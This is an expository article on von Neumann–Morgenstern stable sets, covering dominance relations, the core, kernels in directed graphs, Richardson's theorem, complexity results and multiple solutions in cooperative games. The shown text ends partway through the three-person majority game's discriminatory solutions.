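# Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets: internal and external stability, and where they fail

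## What is a stable set?

In game theory and social choice, a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set is a group of alternatives that can serve as a solution when no single alternative beats all the others. No member of the group beats another member, and every alternative outside the group loses to at least one member. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed the idea in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, as the solution of games in which players can form alliances. The definition requires only a set of alternatives and a relation of "beating" between them, not players or payoffs, so writers on voting also use it, and graph theorists study it under the name "kernel".

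### Alternatives, dominance and the core

Let X be the set of alternatives and let R be a binary relation on X, called dominance, where x R y means "x dominates y". The meaning of dominance depends on the application. In an election, x might dominate y when a majority prefers x to y. In a game, x might dominate y when some group of players prefers x to y and has the power to bring x about. The only requirement on R is that no alternative dominates itself. There may be pairs in which neither alternative dominates the other, and R need not be transitive, so x can dominate y and y can dominate z without x dominating z.

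Richardson's *On Weakly Ordered Systems* (1946), published two years after the book, is nearly this general. It represents dominance as a directed graph, with a point for each alternative and an arrow from x to y whenever x dominates y.

The core is the set of alternatives that nothing dominates. In the drawing, these are the points with no arrow coming in. The core is the obvious first candidate for a solution, since nobody can object to a member by pointing to something that dominates it. If dominance were transitive, one could hope to reach the core by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to an alternative that dominates the current one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe this search and explain why they have to give it up. Without transitivity, y can dominate x, z can dominate y, and x can dominate z, so three improvements lead back to the start. If those are the only alternatives,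 the core is empty.

### Two conditions and one equation

A stable set V has to meet two conditions. Internal stability requires that no member of V dominates another member. External stability requires that for every alternative outside V, some member of V dominates it.

Each condition is easy to satisfy on its own. The empty set is internally stable because it has no members that could dominate one another, and the full set X is externally stable because nothing lies outside it. Adding members to a set can help make it externally stable but can also break internal stability, so the difficulty is satisfying both conditions at once.

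The two requirements fit into a single equation. Write D(V) for the set of all alternatives that at least one member of V dominates. Internal stability means that V has no element in common with D(V), so V lies inside X ∖ D(V), the part of X that remains when D(V) is taken away. External stability means that everything outside V belongs to D(V), so X ∖ D(V) lies inside V. Together they give

V = X ∖ D(V).

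A stable set V consists of exactly those alternatives in X that no member of V dominates. This makes V a fixed point, since removing from X everything that V dominates leaves V itself.

To illustrate the equation, let X = {a, b, c, d} and suppose a R b, b R c and c R d, with no other dominance. Only a is undominated, so the core is {a}. But {a} is not stable, because a does not dominate c or d. The set {a, c} is stable because a dominates b, c dominates d, and neither a nor c dominates the other. D({a, c}) is therefore {b, d}, and removing b and d from X leaves {a, c}.

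The set {a, c} is the only stable set of the chain. Nothing dominates a, so every stable set must contain it, and a excludes b. Only b dominates c, so c must be included, and c excludes d. The core leaves out c because it excludes every dominated alternative, regardless of which alternative dominates it. A stable set excludes only alternatives dominated by its own members, so it can contain c because b is not a member.

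The set {a, d} is internally stable, and adding any other alternative would break that stability, since a dominates b and c dominates d. But neither a nor d dominates c, so {a, d} is not externally stable. This could not happen if dominance always ran both ways. Francis, Hell and Jacob (2021) point out in *On the Kernel and Related Problems in Interval Digraphs* that in an undirected graph, if a set of unconnected points cannot be enlarged, every point outside it is connected to a point in it, so a set with both properties always exists.

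The answer also depends on what X contains. If we delete a from the chain and change nothing else, the unique stable set of the remaining three alternatives is {b, d}. The original stable set contained c but neither b nor d. One therefore has to decide which alternatives count as available before looking for stable sets, and in applications that decision is substantive.

### Two elementary facts

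Every stable set contains the core. If a core element x were outside a stable set V, then by external stability some member of V would dominate x, but nothing dominates a core element. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, record this as a standard fact and prove it the same way for the matching of workers to firms. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2025), in *A Characterization Framework for Stable Sets and Their Variants*, call solutions with this property "core-inclusive" and regard the property as a logical requirement on anything meant to generalise the core.

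No stable set lies strictly inside another. Suppose V and W are both stable, and W contains every member of V and at least one more, x. Since x is outside V, some member of V dominates it, by external stability. That member also belongs to W, so one member of W dominates another, which contradicts W's internal stability. *Von Neumann–Morgenstern Hypergraphs* (Vannucci, 2025) gives a one-line version of this argument.

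If the core is externally stable, it is the only stable set. The core is always internally stable, so external stability makes it a stable set. Any other stable set would have to strictly contain it, which is impossible because no stable set strictly contains another. For the same reason, if two stable sets differ, each has an element that the other lacks. We therefore can't choose between stable sets by looking for the one that contains the others, or trim a stable set down to a smaller one.

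### The circularity

Whether c belongs to the stable set of the chain depends on whether b does, which depends on whether a does. The dependence ends at a because nothing dominates a. In a relation with cycles, the dependence may lead back to where it started, so that an element's membership depends indirectly on itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to feel some "malaise" about this circularity. They replied that the two conditions characterise a property rather than construct a solution, and that one can say without ambiguity whether any given set has that property. Testing {a, c}, for example, requires only R and the set itself. The conditions do not guarantee that exactly one set will pass, and there may be none or several. The circularity does not make the conditions empty, since fifteen of the sixteen subsets of the four-element chain fail them.

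### Dominance between divisions of a payoff

Von Neumann and Morgenstern devised stable sets for a relation that comes from games in which players can make binding agreements and pay each other. Let N be the set of players, numbered 1 to n. A coalition is any group of players. The characteristic function v assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the total payoff S can secure by itself. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025), "by itself" means regardless of what the other players do. The empty coalition gets 0.

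An imputation is a division x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of the whole payoff v(N) in which each player i receives at least v({i}), the amount i could get alone. The imputations are the alternatives, and there are usually infinitely many, even with only a few players.

An imputation x dominates an imputation y if there is a non-empty coalition S such that

- xᵢ > yᵢ for every player i in S, and
- the amounts xᵢ of the players in S add up to at most v(S).

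The inequality for each player means that every member of S prefers x, and the bound on the total means that S can secure what x gives its members. Without the bound, almost any two players could overturn any division by imagining one that gave them both more. The players outside S have no say, and x may leave them badly off.

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) uses another common description of the core, as the set of imputations that no coalition blocks. A coalition blocks an imputation if its members together receive less than the coalition could secure. If x dominates y through S, then S blocks y. Conversely, a coalition that blocks y can divide the shortfall among its members so that each gains. This division extends to a full imputation as long as what is left of v(N) covers what the remaining players could get alone. That is true in any game where separate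 coalitions never lose by merging, so in such games this description and the one above give the same set.

Dominance between imputations need not be transitive, because different coalitions can be responsible for different steps. Take three players, and suppose that any two of them can secure a payoff of 1, that all three together also get 1, and that a single player gets 0. Consider the divisions

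p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), q = (0, 0.6, 0.4), r = (0.4, 0, 0.6).

Players 2 and 3 both prefer q to p and can together secure the 1 that q gives them, so q dominates p. In the same way, r dominates q through players 1 and 3. But dominance is not transitive here, because r does not dominate p. Only player 3 gains in the move from p to r, and player 3 alone can secure nothing. In fact, p dominates r through players 1 and 2.

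The core of this game is empty. An imputation is unblocked only if each of the three pairs of players gets at least 1 in total. Adding the three pairs' payoffs counts every player twice, so the three players together would need at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that such cycles were part of the subject rather than a nuisance that a better theory would remove. Different groups can upset different states of society, and a theory of social organisation has to account for that. The two also noticed the same pattern outside economics, for instance in the relative strength of chess players in a tournament, and regretted that nobody had given such relations a general mathematical treatment.

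### A solution as a "standard of behavior"

The three-player game is a scaled version of the example with which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduce their concept informally. Its solution, in their account, is a system of three imputations, one for each possible alliance:

(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½).

This set is stable. A move from any of the three divisions to another makes one player better off and one worse off, and leaves the third at ½. The player who gains can secure nothing alone, so neither division dominates the other, and the set is internally stable. In any other imputation, at least two players receive less than ½, because if two players had ½ or more each, they would use up the whole payoff and the division would be one of the three. Any two players who receive less than ½ can form a pair and take ½ each, so the division that gives them those amounts dominates the imputation,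 which makes the set externally stable.

The set is stable only as a whole. The imputation q = (0, 0.6, 0.4) dominates one of its members, (½, ½, 0), through players 2 and 3. But q is outside the set, and another member, (½, 0, ½), dominates q through players 1 and 3. Alliances that never form also influence the outcome. Suppose players 1 and 2 are about to join forces and player 1 demands 0.6. Player 2 can point out that players 2 and 3 would do better with half each, and this possibility helps determine the division that players 1 and 2 finally agree on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern speak of the "virtual" existence of such alliances, and they regard the whole system of imputations as more significant than any of its elements.

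Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpret a solution as an accepted "standard of behavior". A society's established order usually allows a range of ways to divide its proceeds, all conforming to some common principle. Internal stability means that the standard has no inner contradictions, since no conforming division dominates another. External stability means that anyone who accepts the standard can use it to discredit a division that does not conform. Karmokar and Mishra describe a stable set as a menu of contracts between firms and workers, with a counter-offer to every contract that is not on it. Removing a contract leaves nothing on the menu that can justify its exclusion, while adding one creates a conflict with a contract already there.

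Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves say that this stability is of an inner kind and operates only if people generally accept the standard in question. They also call the theory "thoroughly static". The argument that (½, 0, ½) upsets q does not describe a sequence of moves that would return the players to where they began. If they did make those moves, the set of acceptable divisions would stay the same, but player 2, who started with ½ and was tempted by 0.6, would end with nothing.

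### Arrows and mutual dominance

A statement about stable sets can be true in one literature and false in another because their conventions differ in two ways.

The more common mistake is to misread the direction of the arrows. Graph theorists define a kernel as a set of points with no arrows between them such that every point outside the set has an arrow to a point in the set. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) traces the notion to section 65 of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) defines a kernel by an equation, in which the points outside the kernel are exactly those that have an arrow into it. This is the same equation as V = X ∖ D(V), provided that arrows run from the dominated alternative to the dominating one. Richardson's arrows run from the dominating alternative to the dominated one. Francis and colleagues use the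 word "solution" for a stable set in a drawing like Richardson's, and note that reversing every arrow turns kernels into solutions and solutions into kernels. In the four-element chain, drawn with arrows from a to b to c to d, the stable set is {a, c}. Applying the definition of a kernel to that drawing would give {b, d}, which is wrong about all four alternatives.

The other difference concerns pairs that dominate each other. Suppose X contains only a and b, with a R b and b R a. If both conditions use the whole of R, then {a} and {b} are each stable, because each alternative dominates the other, while {a, b} fails internal stability. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis instead apply the conditions to the one-way part of R, which keeps x R y only when y R x does not hold. Neither alternative then dominates the other, so the only stable set is {a, b}. The core also changes from the empty set to {a,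 b}. One of Vannucci's examples adds to such a pair a third alternative that neither dominates nor is dominated by either member. Under the whole relation, there are two stable sets, each containing the third alternative and one member of the pair. Under the one-way convention, the only stable set would contain all three alternatives.

Many authors work in settings where two alternatives cannot dominate each other. Richardson rules out mutual dominance by assumption, and it cannot occur in a tournament, a relation in which exactly one of any two alternatives dominates the other. It can occur in games. In one five-player example, a coalition earns 1 for each of the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} that it contains, so all five players together earn 2. The imputation (½, ½, 0, 0, 1) dominates (0, 0, ½, ½, 1) through players 1 and 2, and the second dominates the first through players 3 and 4. Karmokar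 and Mishra note that the same thing can happen in job matching, where two firms may rank a pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to the whole of R, including such pairs, and "stable set" without further qualification has that meaning.

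## Which finite relations have a stable set?

A finite relation without cycles has exactly one stable set, and a finite relation whose cycles all have even length has at least one. Odd cycles can prevent a stable set from existing but often do not, and nobody knows a quick way to determine in every case whether they do. From here on, X is finite, because an infinite relation can lack a stable set even if it has no cycles.

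### Relations without cycles

If R is acyclic, then some alternative is undominated. Consider a search that starts at any alternative and keeps moving to one that dominates the current one. It never returns to an earlier alternative, because that would close a cycle. Since X is finite, the search must stop, and it can stop only at an undominated alternative. The same argument applies to any nonempty subset of X, because deleting alternatives cannot create a cycle.

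This makes the following procedure possible:

1. Accept every alternative that nothing dominates.
2. Delete every alternative that an accepted one dominates.
3. Set the accepted alternatives aside and repeat with whatever is left, counting only dominance among the alternatives that are left.

Each round accepts at least one alternative, so the procedure ends. *A study on token digraphs* (Fernandes, Lintzmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes it in terms of kernels. On the earlier four-element chain, two rounds produce the stable set {a, c}.

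The accepted alternatives form a stable set. External stability holds because the procedure deletes an alternative only when an accepted one dominates it. For internal stability, suppose an accepted alternative x dominates y. The procedure cannot accept y while x remains, because x dominates y, and it deletes y once it accepts x.

An acyclic relation has exactly one stable set, the one this procedure constructs. Let V be any stable set. V contains the core by external stability, and excludes everything the core dominates by internal stability. In later rounds, the procedure accepts an alternative only if everything that dominates it has been deleted. The deleted alternatives are all outside V, so no member of V dominates the new alternative, and external stability puts it in V. The same reasoning applies in every round, so V agrees with the procedure on every alternative. Richardson credits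 von Neumann and Morgenstern's book with the existence and uniqueness results and the construction.

A simple game gives the stable set a practical meaning. Two players take turns removing one or two tokens from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last token wins. The alternatives are the pile sizes from 0 to 10, and x dominates y if a player who faces y tokens can leave x. Thus 0 dominates 1 and 2, while 1 dominates 2 and 3, and so on. The relation is acyclic because the pile only shrinks. Nothing dominates 0, since no move is possible from an empty pile, so the procedure accepts 0 and deletes 1 and 2. Only 1 and 2 dominate 3, so it accepts 3 and deletes 4 and 5. It then accepts 6, deletes 7 and 8, accepts 9 and deletes 10.

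The stable set {0, 3, 6, 9} is the set of positions in which the player about to move loses against good play. By internal stability, no move leads from one of these positions to another. By external stability, a player in any other position can move to one of them. With ten tokens, the first player wins by taking one to leave nine, then taking two whenever the opponent takes one and one whenever the opponent takes two. Gurvich and Naumova (2023), in *More on discrete convexity*, trace the definition of a kernel to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, four decades before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

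Gurvich and Naumova point out that a relation has at most one stable set whenever all its cycles are odd, so uniqueness does not require the absence of all cycles. Suppose V and W are different stable sets, and take an alternative in V but not in W. Some member of W dominates it, and by internal stability that member is not in V. Some member of V therefore dominates that member, and by the same reasoning is not in W. The chain continues to alternate between the two sets and, since X is finite, eventually repeats an alternative. This closes a cycle with an even number of members, so any relation with two stable sets contains an even cycle.

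### Membership around an odd cycle

Take n alternatives in a cycle, x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃ and so on up to xₙ R x₁, with no other dominance. Each alternative has exactly one other that dominates it. A stable set must therefore contain x₂ if it leaves out x₁, and leave out x₂ if it contains x₁. The same is true of every later step, so membership has to alternate all the way round. If n is odd, the alternation returns to x₁ after an odd number of switches, which would put x₁ both inside and outside the set. No stable set exists. (If n is even, the alternation closes up and can begin in either of two ways, which gives two stable sets.)

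Checking the subsets directly also shows that the three-cycle a R b, b R c, c R a has no stable set. Any set with two or more members contains a pair in which one dominates the other, so it is not internally stable. A single member dominates only one of the remaining two, and the empty set dominates nothing, so these sets are not externally stable. Richardson used this example to show that existence can fail, and in voting theory it is known as the Condorcet cycle.

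Adding a fourth alternative d that dominates a and has no other connection to the cycle gives the relation a stable set, {b, d}. Nothing dominates d, so d must be in any stable set, and a must be out. Only a dominates b, so b must be in, and c is out because b dominates it. The three-cycle is still there, but d excludes a whether or not c is in the set. An odd cycle can therefore prevent a stable set from existing, but does not always do so.

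An extra alternative can help only if it dominates a member of the cycle and belongs to the stable set itself. If a dominates d instead of the reverse, d has no effect on which of a, b and c can be members, and those three still have no consistent solution. The same is true if d dominates a but is itself dominated by another alternative e that nothing dominates, because any stable set would then have to include e and exclude d.

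A single three-cycle can prevent a relation of any size from having a stable set. Suppose a relation on a million alternatives has a stable set, and add three new alternatives that form a three-cycle and are unconnected to the rest. Any stable set of the enlarged relation would have to be stable within the three-cycle, since no outside alternative dominates its members. A three-cycle has no stable set, so neither does the enlarged relation. The original set is still stable on the original million alternatives, but the definition requires stability across the whole relation.

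### Richardson's theorem

Richardson proved that every finite relation with no odd cycle has a stable set. The 1946 paper introduced earlier contains only a special case, although authors often cite it for the full result. Gurvich and Naumova date the general theorem to 1953.

The 1946 version assumes that every cycle is even when one ignores the direction of dominance. This excludes any three alternatives with a R b, b R c and a R c, even though they form no directed cycle. Richardson acknowledged that this assumption was too severe for the theory of games. Under it, X splits into two sides P and Q such that dominance runs only between the sides. The proof builds a stable set by starting with all of Q. If P contains an alternative p that no current member from Q dominates, the proof adds p and removes the members of Q that p dominates. It repeats this step until every alternative in P is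 either in the set or dominated by a member from Q. Members from Q are never added back, so no member of the set can later dominate an alternative added from P.

The proof of the general theorem goes through the strong components one at a time. A strong component is a maximal set of alternatives in which each can be reached from every other by a chain of dominance. An alternative that lies on no cycle is a strong component by itself.

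The procedure first finds a component that nothing outside it dominates. It starts with any component, and if an outside alternative dominates a member of that component, it moves to the alternative's component. The search cannot return to a component it has left, because chains of dominance would then run both ways between that component and the next one, making them a single component. So the search stops at a component C that nothing outside dominates. If C has only one member, the procedure accepts that member.

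If C has more members, split it into two sides. Choose a member x, and put each member y on side A if a chain from x to y has an even number of steps, or on side B if it has an odd number. The chain from x to itself with no steps puts x in A. We must check that no y belongs to both sides. If one did, adding a chain from y back to x to both the even chain and the odd chain would give two round trips, one of which has an odd number of steps.

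That round trip may pass through an alternative more than once, so it need not be a cycle. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) shows that the shortest round trip with an odd number of steps must be a cycle. If it visited an alternative twice, splitting it there would give two shorter round trips, one of them odd. So any odd round trip implies an odd cycle, and the theorem assumes there are none.

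Each dominance step inside C therefore goes from A to B or from B to A, so no member of A dominates another. Every member of B is dominated by some member of C, which must be in A. So A is a stable set of C, and we can accept it. We then delete B and everything outside C that A dominates, and repeat the same steps on the alternatives that are neither accepted nor deleted. These still contain no odd cycle, and there are fewer of them each time, so the process ends.

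It remains to check that the accepted alternatives are stable together. Internal stability holds because A cannot dominate anything accepted later, since everything A dominates has been deleted, and nothing accepted later can dominate A, since nothing outside C dominates any member of C. External stability holds because every deleted alternative is dominated by an accepted one. The lecture notes *Graph Theory* (2022), which prove the theorem along these lines, infer internal stability from the fact that the sets accepted at different stages have no common members. That is not enough, because an alternative in one set can still dominate an alternative in another.

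For example, let a, b, c and d form a four-cycle, with a R b, b R c, c R d and d R a, and add c R e and e R f. The four-cycle is a strong component that nothing outside dominates, with sides {a, c} and {b, d}. Accepting {a, c} deletes b, d and e, which leaves f undominated and gives {a, c, f}. Accepting {b, d} deletes a and c, which leaves e undominated; e then deletes f, giving {b, d, e}. If every component has a single member, there is no such choice and the procedure is the one for acyclic relations. Fernandes and colleagues state the theorem as saying that every relation without odd cycles has a unique stable set, which is a mistake, because any even cycle has two.

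Chen, Chen and Zang state in *A Polyhedral Description of Kernels* that the method takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of alternatives. They also restate the theorem as an exact characterisation. R has no odd cycle if and only if every relation made from R by deleting alternatives or individual instances of dominance has a stable set. One direction is easy, because if R has an odd cycle, deleting everything else leaves a relation with no stable set.

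Every finite relation without a stable set therefore contains an odd cycle. In 1980 Pierre Duchet conjectured that one can reduce any such relation to an odd cycle and some unconnected alternatives by removing instances of dominance one at a time, with no stable set appearing along the way. Gurvich and Naumova describe a counterexample with 43 alternatives arranged in a circle, in which each alternative dominates those 1, 7 and 8 places before it. This relation has no stable set, but removing any one of its 129 instances of dominance creates one, so the failure depends on all of them.

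### Odd cycles with extra structure

Later theorems allow odd cycles under restrictions, and their proofs often use a weaker form of stability called a semikernel. A semikernel is an internally stable set that dominates every alternative that dominates one of its members, but it need not dominate anything else. In the proof of Richardson's theorem, side A is a semikernel of the whole relation, because only members of B can dominate members of A, and A dominates every member of B.

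Semikernels are useful because of a lemma in Langlois and Meunier's *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs*: if every non-empty subset of X has a non-empty semikernel, then X has a stable set. One builds the stable set by accepting a non-empty semikernel, deleting everything it dominates, and repeating this with the remaining alternatives until none are left. Nothing accepted later can dominate an earlier choice, because any alternative that dominates that choice has already been deleted.

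Hortensia Galeana-Sánchez and Victor Neumann-Lara used this approach to prove that a stable set exists if every odd cycle has two neighbouring members that each dominate some member of the cycle besides the next one. These extra dominances, which are not steps of the cycle, are called chords. For example, suppose the five-cycle 1 R 2 R 3 R 4 R 5 R 1 also has the chords 1 R 3 and 2 R 4. Then {1, 4} is stable. Without the chords, it would leave 3 undominated, but now 1 dominates both 2 and 3. The set can therefore exclude two neighbours in a row, so membership no longer has to alternate around the cycle, which is impossible when the length is odd.

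Other chords can leave the cycle without a stable set, as happens when the only chord is 1 R 4. If 1 is in the set, then 5 is out, so 4 must be in to dominate 5. This is impossible because 1 dominates 4. If 1 is not in the set, then 2 is in and 3 is out, so 4 is in and 5 is out, and nothing in the set dominates 1. The chord creates a new odd cycle, from 1 to 4 to 5 and back to 1, which has no chords of its own. This is why the theorem imposes its condition on every odd cycle, not only the longest one.

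Langlois and Meunier extend the theorem by giving two further ways in which an odd cycle can qualify. Think of a chord x R y as a shortcut that replaces the cycle's own route from x to y. Call it odd if that route has an odd number of steps, and short if it has two. Two chords with four different ends cross if their ends alternate around the cycle, and they are nested if the route that one replaces lies inside the route that the other replaces. An odd cycle also qualifies if it has

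- two odd chords that neither cross nor are nested, or
- two crossing chords, one short and the other odd.

Different odd cycles in the same relation can qualify in different ways.

Their proof, a streamlined version of the original, is by induction. For any alternative u, let K be a stable set of what remains after removing u and everything it dominates. If no member of K dominates u, then K together with u is stable. Otherwise, chains start at the members of K that dominate u. Each chain goes from a member of K to an outside alternative that dominates it, then to a member of K that dominates that alternative, and so on. A chain that led back to u would close an odd cycle of a kind that the chord conditions rule out. So no chain returns to u, and the members of K that the chains reach form a semikernel.

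These results are of limited use when dominance runs only one way. The only possible chords of a three-cycle are reversals of its steps, and Langlois and Meunier note that under their condition two of the three steps must run both ways. If no two alternatives can dominate each other, as in a tournament, the condition therefore excludes three-cycles. A theorem of Duchet's has the same limitation, since it guarantees a stable set when every odd cycle has at least two steps that run both ways. Nobody knows a common generalisation of that theorem and the extended chord theorem. It is also unknown whether one can check the chord conditions, or find the stable set they guarantee, in polynomial time.

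Bill Sands, Norbert Sauer and Robert Woodrow showed that R has a stable set if it is the union of two transitive relations, even if that union contains cycles. For example, suppose two judges each rank some of the alternatives consistently, and x dominates y if at least one judge ranks x above y. A stable set exists however much the judges disagree. With three judges, there may be no stable set. If one judge ranks only a above b, another only b above c, and the third only c above a, each ranking is transitive, but together they form a three-cycle, which has no stable set.

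The theorem generalises Gale and Shapley's result that a stable matching always exists between two groups, such as men and women who rank one another. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the stable set. Langlois and Meunier weaken the transitivity requirement and keep the fast algorithm. In their version, if x dominates y and y dominates z, both in blue, then either x dominates z in blue, or y and z both dominate x in red. If x dominates y and y dominates z, both in red, then either x dominates z in red, or z dominates both x and y in blue. The exceptions for the two colours are not symmetric, and it is open whether a more general theorem with symmetric conditions holds.

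Endre Boros and Vladimir Gurvich's condition uses a graph in which two alternatives are joined whenever at least one dominates the other. They proved that a stable set exists if this graph is perfect and every clique, meaning a set of alternatives that are all joined to one another, has a member that dominates all its other members. The graph is perfect if, in the graph and in every part of it obtained by deleting alternatives, the size of the largest clique equals the smallest number of colours needed to give joined alternatives different colours.

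Neither requirement is enough on its own, as two relations without a stable set show. The graph of a lone three-cycle is perfect, but its three members form a clique and none of them dominates the other two. In a lone five-cycle, the largest cliques are pairs, and each pair has a member that dominates the other, but the graph is not perfect because it needs three colours. Claude Berge and Duchet had conjectured the theorem and its converse in 1983. The converse is that for any graph that is not perfect, one can choose directions of dominance that satisfy the clique requirement and leave no stable set. As Gurvich and Naumova explain, the converse follows from the strong perfect graph theorem, proved in 2002.

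Chen and colleagues point out that none of the theorem's known proofs gives a polynomial-time method for finding the stable set. According to Langlois and Meunier, even checking the clique requirement is NP-complete for perfect graphs, which makes a fast general test unlikely. A stronger requirement, that at least two steps of every three-cycle run both ways, is easy to check and can be used instead. It is not known whether this stronger requirement also singles out the perfect graphs. Boros and Gurvich had published a seven-point graph that would have been a counterexample, but Langlois and Meunier found a way to direct its connections that meets the stronger requirement and has no stable set, so the counterexample fails.

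### How hard is it to decide?

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The three-cycle with a fourth alternative that dominates one member satisfies none of them, yet it has a stable set. In 1973 Václav Chvátal proved that deciding whether a finite relation has a stable set is NP-complete, which gives reason to doubt that any convenient condition could cover every case. One can check a proposed stable set quickly, but a polynomial-time method for deciding whether one exists would also yield polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

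Chvátal's proof translates a standard problem in logic into a question about stable sets. The problem concerns formulas made of clauses, each of which lists three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. Fernandes and colleagues describe the translation and illustrate it with the formula

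(x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₂ or not-x₃ or not-x₄).

Each variable has two alternatives, one for the variable itself and one for its negation, and these dominate each other. Nothing else dominates either of them, so a stable set must contain exactly one, as with the mutually dominating pair discussed earlier. Treating the chosen literals as true gives every variable a value.

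Each clause adds three more alternatives, one for each of its literals, which form a three-cycle. Each literal in the clause also dominates its matching alternative in the cycle. The example has four variables and three clauses, so the relation has 8 + 9 = 17 alternatives.

If the chosen values make every literal in a clause false, no member of the set outside the clause's three-cycle dominates any alternative in it. The cycle then behaves like a three-cycle on its own, so these values give no stable set. If exactly one literal is true, it excludes the matching alternative in the cycle, just as d excluded a in the earlier example. One of the two remaining alternatives dominates the other, and the set contains the dominant one. If two literals are true, the set contains the one remaining alternative, and if all three are true, it contains none from the cycle. So the relation has a stable set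 exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

In the example, setting x₁, x₂ and x₄ true and x₃ false satisfies the formula. The first two clauses have one true literal each, x₁ and x₄, and the third has two, x₂ and not-x₃. The corresponding stable set consists of the four true literals and one alternative from each three-cycle, seven in all. The truth values determine which alternative comes from each cycle, so the relation has exactly as many stable sets as the formula has solutions.

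Deciding whether a stable set exists remains hard when the relation is simple in other respects. Chen and colleagues cite Aviezri Fraenkel's result that the problem is NP-complete even if the relation can be drawn in the plane without crossing arrows and each alternative takes part in at most three instances of dominance. *On the existence of 3- and 4-kernels in digraphs* (2016) notes that if two colours are enough to give related alternatives different colours, a stable set always exists, by Richardson's 1946 theorem, but if three are needed, the problem is NP-complete. *Counting Kernels in Directed Graphs with Arbitrary Orientations* (2022) proves that it is also NP-complete for cographs, graphs with no induced path on four points, if dominance may run both ways. Cographs are perfect, so the clique requirement in Boros and Gurvich's theorem cannot be dropped.

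Chen and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a relation has a stable set with at most a given number k of members, even if the relation is bipartite and planar and each alternative is involved in at most three instances of dominance. Such a relation always has a stable set, and Richardson's method finds one quickly, but the method does not control the set's size.

*Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) translates in the opposite direction, from stable sets into logic. It uses one true-or-false variable for each alternative to record whether that alternative is in the set. For each instance of dominance, a clause rules out having both alternatives in the set. For each alternative, another clause requires that it or something that dominates it be in the set. The solutions of the resulting formula are exactly the stable sets, so general-purpose programs for solving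 logical formulas can search for them. These programs may succeed quickly on many relations, but NP-completeness makes it unlikely that any program does so on all of them.

Unless every problem in the class NP can be solved in polynomial time, no condition that can be checked in polynomial time holds for exactly the finite relations with a stable set. A stable set is itself a short proof that one exists, but it is doubtful that every relation without one has a short, quickly checkable proof that none exists. If all of them did, every unsatisfiable formula would also have such a proof of its unsatisfiability, which most computer scientists also doubt.

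A list of forbidden patterns cannot characterise these relations either, even if one ignores the time it takes to check. Chen and colleagues point out that if one adds to any relation an alternative that dominates all the others, that alternative alone is the unique stable set, yet every pattern in the original relation is still there. Requiring a stable set for X and for every subset of X, with dominance within each subset unchanged, avoids this objection. But Chen and colleagues report that, despite extensive research, no good characterisation of the relations that meet this stronger requirement is known.

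## What does it mean that there can be several stable sets?

When a relation has several stable sets, each satisfies both stability conditions, so the conditions give no reason to prefer one. A single stable set may exclude almost every alternative even when every alternative belongs to at least one of them. Whether this is a defect depends on what one expects a solution to do.

### Small relations with many stable sets

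In the four-cycle a R b, b R c, c R d, d R a, the stable sets are {a, c} and {b, d}. Each alternative belongs to exactly one of them. We cannot choose between the two sets using only the dominance relation R. If we rename a as b, b as c, c as d and d as a, R stays the same but {a, c} becomes {b, d}, so a rule that used only R to select one set would have to select the other as well.

The number of stable sets can grow exponentially with the number of alternatives. If a relation consists of n separate four-cycles with no dominance between them, each of its stable sets combines one stable set from each cycle. Each cycle has two, and the choices are independent, so the relation has 2ⁿ stable sets. With 25 cycles, or 100 alternatives, that is more than 33 million. The number grows even faster if the cycles are replaced by groups of three alternatives that all dominate one another. Each group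 has three stable sets with one member each, so 33 groups, or 99 alternatives, have 3³³ stable sets, which is more than five quadrillion.

Dominance in the groups of three is symmetric, meaning it always runs both ways. The stable sets of a symmetric relation are exactly the maximal sets of mutually unrelated alternatives, those that cannot be enlarged without including two related alternatives. This is the undirected case mentioned earlier, in which every such set is automatically externally stable.

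Stable sets of the same problem can even differ in size. In a star, a central alternative and each of 100 outer alternatives dominate each other, but no outer alternative dominates another. The centre alone is a stable set because it dominates everything else. The only other stable set consists of all 100 outer alternatives, which must be included if the centre is left out because nothing else dominates them. If the alternatives were candidates for a shortlist, the definition would not determine even roughly how long the list should be.

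### The three-person majority game

In the three-person majority game introduced earlier, any two players can take the whole payoff of 1, and a player alone gets nothing. An imputation x dominates y exactly when two players get more in x than in y. The three players cannot all get more, because the payoffs in each imputation add up to 1.

Between any two different imputations, the players' gains and losses cancel, so there are only three possibilities: two players gain and one loses, one gains and two lose, or one gains, one loses and the third gets the same. One imputation dominates the other in the first two cases, but neither dominates in the last. A set of imputations is therefore internally stable exactly when any two of its members give some player the same share.

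The stable set discussed earlier, {(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½)}, passes this test because any two of its members give ½ to the same player. It is called the symmetric solution because it treats all three players alike.

There are also stable sets that single out one player. Fix player 3's share at some c with 0 ≤ c < ½, and let players 1 and 2 divide the rest in every possible way:

D₃(c) = {(x, 1 − c − x, c) : 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 − c}.

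In *Lectures on Game Theory*, Aumann calls such solutions discriminatory. D₃(c) is internally stable because player 3 gets c in every imputation in the set. For external stability, every imputation y that gives player 3 a different amount must be dominated by some imputation in D₃(c).

- If player 3 gets more than c in y, then players 1 and 2 together get less than 1 − c. Some member of D₃(c) gives both of them more, and it dominates y through that pair. For example, with c = 0.1, the member (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) dominates (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).
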